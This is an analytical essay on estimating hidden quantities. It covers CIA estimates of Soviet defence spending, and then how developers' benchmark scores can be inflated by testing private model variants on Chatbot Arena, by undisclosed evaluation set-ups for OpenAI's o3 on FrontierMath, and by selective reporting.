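*The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), an investigation by the magazine Business Week, gives the most detailed account of how the agency discovered its mistake. In late 1974 or early 1975, evidence was building up against the agency's figures. Spies had obtained the cost of particular items, including ships. The weapons that Israel captured in the 1973 war were more sophisticated than expected. The agency also had remarks about defence that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Premier Alexei Kosygin had made in closed official meetings. A joint task force with the Defense Intelligence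 Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, reviewed this evidence and raised the estimated share of spending on weapons and construction from 20 to 40%. It also lowered its estimates for other items, so the total hardly changed.

Then one analyst from each agency got permission to go "into the field" and look for the Soviet government's own secret assessments of its defence costs. They came back with evidence that the CIA's total for 1970 was only about half the true figure. According to Daniel Graham, a former head of the DIA, CIA staff tried to discredit this evidence, and the agency gave way only because the former defence secretary James Schlesinger insisted on a formal review. One analyst doubted that economic analysis would ever have caught the error.

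According to the CIA's account, as reported by Harrison, a figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970 reached the West, but the agency would have revised its estimate anyway because it was already updating its prices. This is plausible, since its last full set of conversion ratios dated from a Soviet price reform of 1955 and it was replacing them with ratios based on a 1967 reform. But the agency published neither the secret documents nor the detailed prices, so outsiders could not tell whether the new prices alone would have doubled the total.

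The magazine's breakdown of the 1975 estimate, in billions of roubles, shows where the increase fell.

| | Before revision | After revision | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9% |
| Pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 | 24% |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 | 156% |
| Weapons and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 | 282% |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 | 91% |

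If the arms industry was half as efficient as the CIA had thought, its products should have cost twice as much. But the estimate for weapons and construction almost quadrupled, so Business Week concluded that the CIA had probably also underestimated the number or quality of Soviet weapons.

The task force's earlier work may explain the discrepancy. By raising weapons and construction to 40% of an unchanged total, it would have increased spending on them from 5.5 billion roubles to about 11 billion. Then doubling every item would have brought that to 22 billion, close to the final figure. If so, the first increase reflected a higher opinion of Soviet weapons, and only the second, which the CIA described to Congress, was about prices. This explanation doesn't rule out the magazine's suspicion that the analysts simply doubled every item to match the total from the secret documents.

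Some insiders did not accept the agency's explanation either. Samuel Wilson, the DIA's director in 1976, declined to endorse the CIA's emphasis on inefficiency. According to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a high official outside the CIA said that most of the revision reflected better weapons. Even an exact count of Soviet armoured vehicles, for example, could miss the costly equipment they carried to protect their crews from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The vehicles had carried it for several years before the CIA learned of it from those that Israel captured.

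The new estimates held up for a while. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put Soviet defence spending, as the Americans defined it, at 40 to 45 billion roubles in 1970 and 52 to 57 billion in 1976, still growing by 4 to 5% a year.

### Too low or too high

William Lee had left the CIA after eleven years, and Steven Rosefielde was an economist who later rejected the Soviet growth statistics altogether. They thought that even the doubled estimates were too low or rested on bad methods. They argued that the building blocks could never cover everything, that the agency mistook improvements in weapons for inflation, and that nobody outside could check its work. Igor Birman, an economist who had been director of planning at three Soviet factories before he emigrated in 1974, put defence as high as 30% of GNP. Other economists criticised his approach as unscientific because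 he relied partly on his own experience of Soviet life.

The CIA replied that other sources supported its figures and that other intelligence services accepted them. Outsiders could not easily assess either argument. Becker thought the agency probably missed some items, but saw little evidence that the shortfall was large.

Lee's own method started from published Soviet statistics. He subtracted everything that went to civilian users from the machinery industry's total output and treated the remainder as weapons. A 1937 document later found in the archives shows that Soviet officials feared exactly this calculation. However, small percentage errors in the two totals can produce a large percentage error in the remainder. If machinery output is 100, give or take 3, and civilian use is 80, give or take 3, the remainder could be anything from 14 to 26.

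From the other side, the economist Franklyn Holzman argued that the CIA's dollar comparisons made the Soviet forces look too large. The Soviet Union used many cheap conscripts, and pricing them at American wages inflated the total. Suppose the hypothetical army above has a rival with half as many soldiers and twice as many weapons. The army costs 80% as much as its rival at dollar prices, but only 62% as much at rouble prices, using the higher ratio of 0.6. The same index-number problem gave the Soviet economy two growth rates.

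The CIA accepted the principle but said it could not do the rouble comparison properly, because it had no rouble prices for American weapons that Soviet industry could not make. Its first rough attempts suggested that the choice of currency made little difference, but later ones showed a larger effect. For 1973 to 1987, Soviet military activity exceeded American activity by 21% when measured in dollars and by 7% when measured in roubles. Holzman was right about the direction of the bias, which accounted for most of the apparent Soviet lead.

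The agency also got the trend wrong. Until 1982 it reported that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year. In 1983, after its analysts rechecked their equipment counts, it announced that weapons purchases had been flat since the mid-1970s. This correction came mainly from the quantities, whereas in 1976 the agency had blamed its prices. Noren recalls that senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon strongly resisted the new finding because President Reagan's military build-up was gathering pace.

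Although the argument was bitter, the estimates by the CIA and its fiercest critics ended up close together. The table gives Harrison's comparison for 1980, in that year's prices. It includes an estimate by the economist Dmitri Steinberg, who had tried to reconstruct the hidden parts of the Soviet national accounts.

| Estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
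|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Steinberg | 81 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget, as disclosed in 1989 | 49 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 49 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17 | 2.8% |

Agreement among the top four rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts all knew one another's figures. Rosefielde and Lee also both accused the CIA of adjusting its estimates to fit theirs.

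### Asking thousands of émigrés

The two analysts who went into the field sought one secret number, while two academic projects asked large groups of émigrés about things they had seen for themselves. In 1950 and 1951 the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, paid for by the US Air Force, questioned refugees who had ended up in the West during the war and refused to go home. It recorded more than 700 interviews and collected more than 2,500 long questionnaires. In the 1980s the Soviet Interview Project, led by the economist James Millar at the University of Illinois, surveyed 2,793 people who had arrived in the United States between 1979 and 1982.

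Neither sample resembled the Soviet population. The Harvard refugees had reasons to dislike the regime, and their memories of Soviet life ended in the early 1940s. Millar's respondents were mostly Jewish, well educated and from large cities, so his team claimed to describe only the European population of the larger Soviet cities. His interviewers asked about each person's last normal period of life in the Soviet Union, before plans to emigrate disrupted it. They questioned more than one member of some households, which let them compare the answers.

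Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer, who analysed the Harvard material, relied more on differences between groups, such as workers and professionals, than on the overall share of refugees who held a given opinion. If hostility to the regime biases every group's answers about equally, it cancels out when the groups are compared, as in Nove's law of equal cheating. Answers that go against the expected bias also deserve extra weight. For example, the Harvard refugees largely approved of state-funded health care and schooling, and most of Millar's respondents had been satisfied with their housing and jobs.

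Former managers were the most useful informants for economists. Joseph Berliner used the Harvard interviews to describe how factory directors hid spare capacity, traded favours for supplies and falsified reports. The party files on padding that Harrison later studied confirm the falsification and add dates and amounts, which the interviews could not provide. Such surveys did not help economists estimate total defence spending, because hardly anyone in the Soviet Union knew the figure.

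### The budget disclosed in 1989

According to Masliukov, summary figures on defence were so secret until 1988 that even some Politburo members never saw them. Typing pools could not copy them, and authorised officials carried them by hand. Two Soviet generals wrote that only four men knew the true scale of military funding. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, recalled learning when he took office in 1985 that defence took 20% of GNP, not 6%. Harrison doubts that anyone had given Gorbachev a figure calculated that way so early, and his government's later disclosures do not support the figure.

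In 1989 the Soviet government announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, more than four times the old official figure. About 35 billion went on weapons, 21 billion on maintaining the forces and 14 billion on research. The announcement confirmed what every Western analyst had said, that the old official figure was too low. But on the same basis the 1980 figure was only 49 billion roubles, about half the CIA's estimate. It matched the Stockholm institute's estimate, which many in Washington had considered far too low.

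Part of the gap comes from prices. Arms factories and their suppliers received large subsidies, so the defence ministry paid much less for weapons than they cost to make. Steinberg estimated that in 1988 the ministry spent 34.2 billion roubles on weapons that cost the economy 78.9 billion, or 2.3 times as much. If that ratio also held in 1980, and weapons took the same share of the budget as in 1989, the full cost of defence in 1980 was about 78 billion roubles, much closer to the CIA's estimate of 94 billion. This calculation is rough, and the subsidy figures are one economist's estimate.

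The total also depends on what counts as defence. Masliukov and Glubokov listed items worth up to another 15 billion roubles in 1989, such as investment in arms factories and reserves for wartime production, though most countries would leave these out. Steinberg asked statistical officials and former arms-industry managers in Moscow in 1990 and 1991 about hidden costs of every kind, and could not get the total for 1989 above 133 billion roubles. The 77 billion could be an honest account of what the ministry paid, while defence cost the country far more.

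### A document that may not be genuine

In 1991 or 1992 the British economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of a thirteen-page Soviet report, marked top secret and dated January 1981. The report, signed by the regional party leader Boris Konoplev, gave defence spending for 1980 as 165.6 billion roubles, over 50% more than the highest Western estimate. Wiles and Harrison thought it was probably genuine, but did not circulate it widely while they waited for confirmation. None came, and Harrison published the figures in 2003, after Wiles had died.

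Removing pensions, construction and the rent of foreign bases, to match international definitions, lowers the total to 138 billion roubles, or 22% of GNP. Germany was spending a similar share in 1939. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 1989 budget, even after allowing for subsidies. The budget and Konoplev's report nearly agree on weapons, where analysts expected any hidden spending to be. More than half of the gap between them comes from the upkeep of the forces, which was nearly three times as high in Konoplev's report.

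The numbers look too regular for a real budget. Upkeep takes exactly 40% of the five-year total, weapons 25%, and research and construction 10% each. Spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion roubles in each of three successive years. Harrison scored the document out of ten on four tests of authenticity. He gave it 7 for the state of the copy, 6 for completeness, 8 for its resemblance to other official papers and 0 for support from other evidence. The total, 21 out of 40, is about what one would get by tossing a coin.

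A forger might have avoided such round percentages, and nobody had an obvious motive to forge the report. Harrison favours the explanation that Konoplev's team got the total from the finance ministry but could not get the details from the armed forces. Even for a secret report to the country's leaders, the defence ministry may have given the team only rough percentages and left it to calculate the amounts in roubles.

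## Private model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers launched in 2023, members of the public put questions to AI models and judge the answers. By 2025 it was the most closely watched ranking of chatbots. A company could not choose the questions or the scoring rule, but it could enter several versions of a model and make only one version's score public.

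A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the probability that a voter prefers it is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A model with a 100-point lead is therefore expected to win 64% of the votes between the two, and a model with a 10-point lead 51.4%. The operators choose the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

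### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, in early April 2025. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, gave an Arena rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That rating placed the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the released model soon noticed that it didn't write the chatty, emoji-filled answers that Arena voters had favored.

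The operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. They then added the released version to the leaderboard. The Decoder (2025) reported that it ranked 32nd by 12 April, but cautioned that score differences between models are often marginal.

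The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't depend on voters. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, the released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on this index when it came out. The index and the Arena leaderboard cover different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but neither puts the released Maverick near second place.

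Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But readers couldn't tell from the label that the rating belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

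In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. If so, the problem went beyond Arena. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, treat the remark as an admission of manipulation. However, LeCun was leaving to found his own company and wasn't speaking for Meta. Like the former Soviet managers, he could confirm that a practice existed, but his reported remarks don't show how much it raised the scores.

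### Counting the hidden versions

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 launch. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They had started asking questions in November 2024, when one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting fewer contests than its rivals.

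The researchers' data covered 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers, but it didn't reveal the private versions because the operators had removed them from the records they released. To find them, the researchers wrote a script that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and prompted the unnamed models for their identity. Over 5,864 contests, 27 models with code names such as "kronus" and "polus" gave answers that identified them as Meta's. The researchers attributed 10 private models to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

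A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental entries answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. The researchers could not identify 14 other models, and the script may have missed some. The figure of 27 is a good estimate of how many versions Meta tested, but Meta launched two Llama 4 models that month, so the versions may not all have been candidates for the same place in the announcement.

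Arena denied favouring any developer. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It also said it had published results only for publicly available models. The two sides therefore agreed that a company could test many versions while the public saw only the score of the one it released, which is the point that matters for interpreting the ratings.

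### How much luck adds

Suppose a company enters *N* versions that are all equally good, with a true rating of *μ*. Arena measures version *k* as *μ* + *s* × *z*ₖ. Here *s* is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and *z*ₖ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because *μ* and *s* are the same for every version, the version with the largest *z* gets the highest rating. If the company publishes that rating, then on average

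published rating = *μ* + *s* × *m*(*N*),

where *m*(*N*) is the expected value of the largest of *N* draws. For a single version *m* is 0, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly because each extra version is less likely to beat all the others. The 27th has only a 1 in 27 chance of beating the previous 26.

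When two models are evenly matched, *n* votes give an estimate of the logarithm of the odds of winning with a standard error of 2/√*n*. One unit on that scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points, so *s*, the standard error in rating points, is about 347/√*n*. The table shows how many points the best of several equally good versions gains by luck on average.

| Votes per version | Error *s* | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
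|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15.5 | 24 | 31 | 35 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

If 27 versions all have a true rating of 1,300 and each gets 3,000 votes, the highest score, which the company publishes, will average about 1,313. An analyst who knows the number of versions, *N*, and the standard error of each score, *s*, can subtract the 13 points. The highest of 27 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.5*s*, so the corrected rating has an error of about 3 points, half the error from testing a single version. The analyst doesn't need the losing scores, as long as the company discloses how many there were and the versions are equally good.

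The usual margin of error does not account for selecting the best of several results. A 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the rating, so a single test has a 2.5% chance of overshooting by more than 12 points. For the best of 27 tests, that chance is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the real leaderboard by entering the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The two entries received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the ratings agreed within their margins of error, which is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from this kind of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies an *s* of roughly 11, so choosing the better of two identical entries would gain about 6 points on average.

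The two sides also disagreed about how much a lab gains from testing many versions. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14. Singh and colleagues give 18 for identical versions because they approximate *m*(*N*) as √(2 ln *N*), which is too high for numbers like these. These estimates are fairly close, but Singh and colleagues' main simulation showed a gain of about 50 points from only 20 versions, and a summary in their paper gives 100 points from 10. Arena complained that the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. The larger gains depend on assuming that some versions are really better than others.

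### When some versions are better

If the versions' true ratings vary with standard deviation *σ*, their measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(*σ*² + *s*²). The winner's measured rating then exceeds the average version's true rating by *m*(*N*) × √(*σ*² + *s*²) on average. With 27 versions, 3,000 votes each and a *σ* of 20, the gap is about 42 points.

The real share of this lead is *σ*² ÷ (*σ*² + *s*²), or 91%, so the winner is about 38 points better than the average version, and luck adds only 4. An analyst who assumed the versions were equally good would subtract 13 points and underrate the winner by 9. The correction therefore requires an estimate of *σ* as well as *N* and *s*, and usually only the company has the scores needed to estimate *σ*.

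If the company releases the winner, its customers get the 38-point improvement. The Decoder reported that Arena's operators defended private testing on these grounds, telling critics that if it helps companies satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing". If the company releases an average version instead, all 42 points belong to a model that customers can't get.

Luck alone almost certainly can't explain Maverick's fall from 2nd place to 32nd. In another experiment by the Cohere team, two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. If models were spaced about as closely where Maverick fell, a drop of thirty places would be more than 100 points. Luck would add about 13 points to the best of 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each. The comparison is rough, but it fits the operators' account that Meta had entered a model customised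 for voters.

Even a real improvement on Arena may not carry over to other tasks. Companies that test there also receive users' questions, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times, each time with a different share of Arena data. As the share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate against a Meta model of similar size rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out in reply that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would respond. It still shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style questions without improving on MMLU.

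### If the number stays secret

An analyst who doesn't know *N* can still bound the effect of luck. Even with 1,000 equally good versions, *m*(*N*) is only 3.2, so at 3,000 votes each, luck adds between 0 and about 21 points on average. A 40-point lead over a rival is probably too big to be luck, but a 10-point lead could easily come from one company testing more versions than the other. If a company tests the same number of versions before every launch, with similar numbers of votes, the points added by luck cancel out when an analyst compares its successive models, as in Nove's law of equal cheating. If it goes from testing one version to testing 27, its new model gains 13 points from luck.

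The effect of real differences between versions has no similar limit, because *σ* could be large. A formula also can't show whether the version with the published rating is the one available to the public. Outsiders could check this for Maverick because Meta had released the model for download. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders have to trust that the ranked and public versions are the same.

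Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rule it introduced on 18 September 2025 gives a "preliminary" tag to any model that a company first tests anonymously and then releases, until the model has enough new votes. The published description doesn't mention a minimum number of versions.

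New votes help for the same reason that re-running a published test does. The company chose its winner before anyone cast them, so luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect them. Combining them with the old votes removes only part of the bonus. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones shrinks it from 13 points to about 8. A rating based on the new votes alone would have no bonus, and an analyst could use it without knowing *N*.

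Arena now also gives each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. The range makes it harder to present a near-tie as a clear win, but the margins are still centred on a rating that may include the bonus.

The changelog, which runs to 26 October 2026, lists no limit on private versions and no requirement that companies disclose how many they have tested. If a company doesn't disclose the number, an analyst has to estimate it from the anonymous models on the site, as the Cohere team did.

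## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath and other scores measured twice

In April 2025, while Llama 4 Maverick was falling in the Arena rankings, Epoch AI retested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch's own collection of original mathematics problems. Like Maverick, o3 had launched with an impressive score. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, so the score doesn't depend on voters' preferences.

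### 25% in December, 10% in April

OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it, and reported a FrontierMath score of just over 25%. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and its contract kept Epoch from disclosing this until the day of the o3 announcement. In a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one of Epoch's contractors complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch replied there that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and another reader urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing.

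Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch was still finalising those 50 when it published the statement, after the o3 announcement, so they can't have been used to check the December score.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch reported that the released model had scored about 10% in its own FrontierMath test. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) took the discrepancy with OpenAI's figure as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks more closely.

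### What changed between the two tests

Epoch had no part in OpenAI's test. Epoch suggests on a results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, that OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing power, or used different questions. The model had also changed between the two tests.

Outsiders can bound only the effect of using different questions. OpenAI probably used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A score of 25% on the early set is 45 problems, and 10% on the larger set is 29. Suppose, for simplicity, that the larger set contains all 180 early problems. A model that solved 45 of them would then score at least 15.5% on the larger set, even if it failed every added problem. The change of questions therefore explains at most 9.5 of the 15 points. The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance doesn't explain it either.

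OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released was a different model from the December preview. ARC Prize had tested both on ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. The preview scored 76% with a low computing budget and 88% with a high one. The released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. ARC Prize ran both tests, so a change of tester can't explain the drop. But the two models' "low" settings had different computing budgets, which may explain some of it.

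According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, using 172 times as much compute raised the preview's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, or about 1.6 points per doubling. On FrontierMath, Epoch's own token limit may have been too low. In November 2025 Epoch raised it tenfold, to 1 million tokens per problem, because models kept running out. Its April test of o3 probably allowed only about 100,000, so the 10% score may understate what even the released model could do.

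The best evidence on tools comes from a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested on its newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in 2026. Astra scored 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). A difference in tools could therefore change a score by more than the whole o3 gap, though nobody has shown that it did so on FrontierMath.

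Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the model, the computing budget or the tools, because OpenAI never released the preview and Epoch doesn't know what set-up OpenAI used. The three also interact, since a larger computing budget helps a model more when it has good tools. Epoch had the same difficulty with the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32% for that model, Epoch got a different result, and *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's comment, "We lack full insight into their methods." The December figure for o3 remains unconfirmed, but Epoch's result doesn't show that it was false.

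### Whether seeing the problems helped

If o3 had learned FrontierMath solutions in training, its score would overstate its mathematical ability. Learning the solutions could have raised both scores, but it is a poor explanation for the fall from 25% to 10%, because it should have helped the released model as well.

The held-out problems allow a direct check on later models. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch reported that on Tiers 1–3, the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. The difference was not statistically significant, but the second group had only 53 problems, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 points, which is wide enough to include a substantial benefit from access to the solutions.

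On Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems, OpenAI's models instead did better on the problems OpenAI could not see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the hidden ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 18% (5 of 28) and 50% (10 of 20), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. This is evidence against memorisation, unless the hidden problems are easier. An analyst could check by giving both groups to another company's model, which has seen neither, and subtracting the gap between its two scores from the gap for OpenAI's model.

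### FrontierMath scores since then

Both o3 scores also came from a flawed set of problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. On 12 June Epoch released a revised version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the total. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's digest of Epoch's posts, reports that the revision raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

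Before the revision, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model "saturates" Tier 4 with a score of 98%. Since later models have scored well above 25%, the remaining question about o3 is how far OpenAI's unreleased model was ahead of the one it sold.

Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points and an outsider can convert the percentages to problems solved. Astra's exact score of 97.6% is 40 out of 41. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that the scores of the models listed beside Astra had changed within hours. The table adds the number of problems each percentage implies.

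| Tier 4 score on OpenAI's page | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (40) | 97.6% (40) | 97.6% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% (36) | 78% (32) | 83% (34) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% (34) | 80.5% (33) | 83% (34) |

Astra's lead over Anthropic's model went from four problems to eight, then to six. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, tools and run, and that it had corrected the page to give its best estimates. Some of the other changes favoured Anthropic. According to a note on the page, scores were also "the maximum at any effort", so OpenAI was choosing the best of several results, as companies could on Chatbot Arena.

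Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers pointed out to Forlini that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of test items, so nobody can convert those percentages into counts.

### How often a second measurement disagrees

A gap like o3's is discovered only if someone measures again. In the collection behind *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party, often someone other than the developer. Developers were the sole source in 15.1% of cases for agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step work with tools, and in 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

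In 94 of the 181 groups (52%) where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Among all pairs with more than one reporter, the share was only 7.2%, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which results are treated as comparable. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test as small as Tier 4, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 6 points. And a count of disagreements doesn't show whether developers' figures were usually higher.

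In an early case cited in *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on the knowledge test MMLU in 2023, while outside researchers got 65.2%.

Readers can seldom find out why two scores differ. For 180 pairs in the *Evaluation Cards* collection, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. The project checked whether each report included the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Outsiders had supplied 16.6% of this information and developers 0.0%. The project gathers much of its data automatically, so it may have missed settings that a developer mentioned only in a long document.

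A second measurement can also be wrong. *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes Epoch's two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, one through the ChatGPT website and one with Epoch's usual software. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran about 100 everyday tasks on leading models every day for two weeks in August 2026, and found that scores varied enough to change the rankings. In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, possibly because OpenAI had altered it after release. An outsider who retests a model months after launch may no longer be testing the model that the developer measured.

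### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

With so few results measured twice, an analyst can instead ask whether a model's scores fit together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which placed Maverick 15th, makes this possible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has a single ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is

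score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function *σ* turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is shallower the more the questions vary in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's ability at 2.65, o3's at 2.51 and GPT-4o's at 1.77. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 65%, 51% and 5%. This benchmark clearly separates GPT-4o from the other two, but it would be useless for comparing models with abilities below 1, which would all score close to zero. Combining benchmarks of different difficulty avoids this problem.

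The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The scores alone don't fix the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers therefore gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses larger numbers. In September 2026 it stood at 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

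A score far above the prediction is worth checking, but it may reflect a real speciality. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index can't correct every flattering score, because it takes some results from outside sources that used different set-ups and uses the highest score when a model has several on one benchmark.

### Do models do better on the benchmarks that labs publicise?

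Ho and colleagues used the same method to look for signs that labs train for particular benchmarks or report them selectively. If labs do either, models should look more capable on the benchmarks that labs publicise than on those they don't. The researchers took nine publicised and ten unpublicised benchmarks, all from 2024 or later, and used each group to make a separate estimate of each model's ability.

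The estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. Leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two to three months of progress. The researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups to test whether the gap could be due to chance. On average, 22% of these splits gave a gap at least as large, so the result was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, paid for the work and employed two of the five authors.

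The test was too weak to rule out a distortion large enough to reorder the ten best models, which were all within about 0.2 units of each other. If gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, a gap would have had to reach roughly 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. The threshold depends on whether the researchers counted gaps in one direction or both. The test also averaged over all the models, so it could have missed inflated scores from a single company.

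The definition of a publicised benchmark is a bigger problem, because a benchmark counted as publicised for every model if any of eight companies had reported even one score on it. One announcement by OpenAI therefore put FrontierMath in the publicised group even for models whose developers had never mentioned it. A company can also train for a benchmark without publishing its score. Both errors make the two groups more alike and shrink the gap between them.

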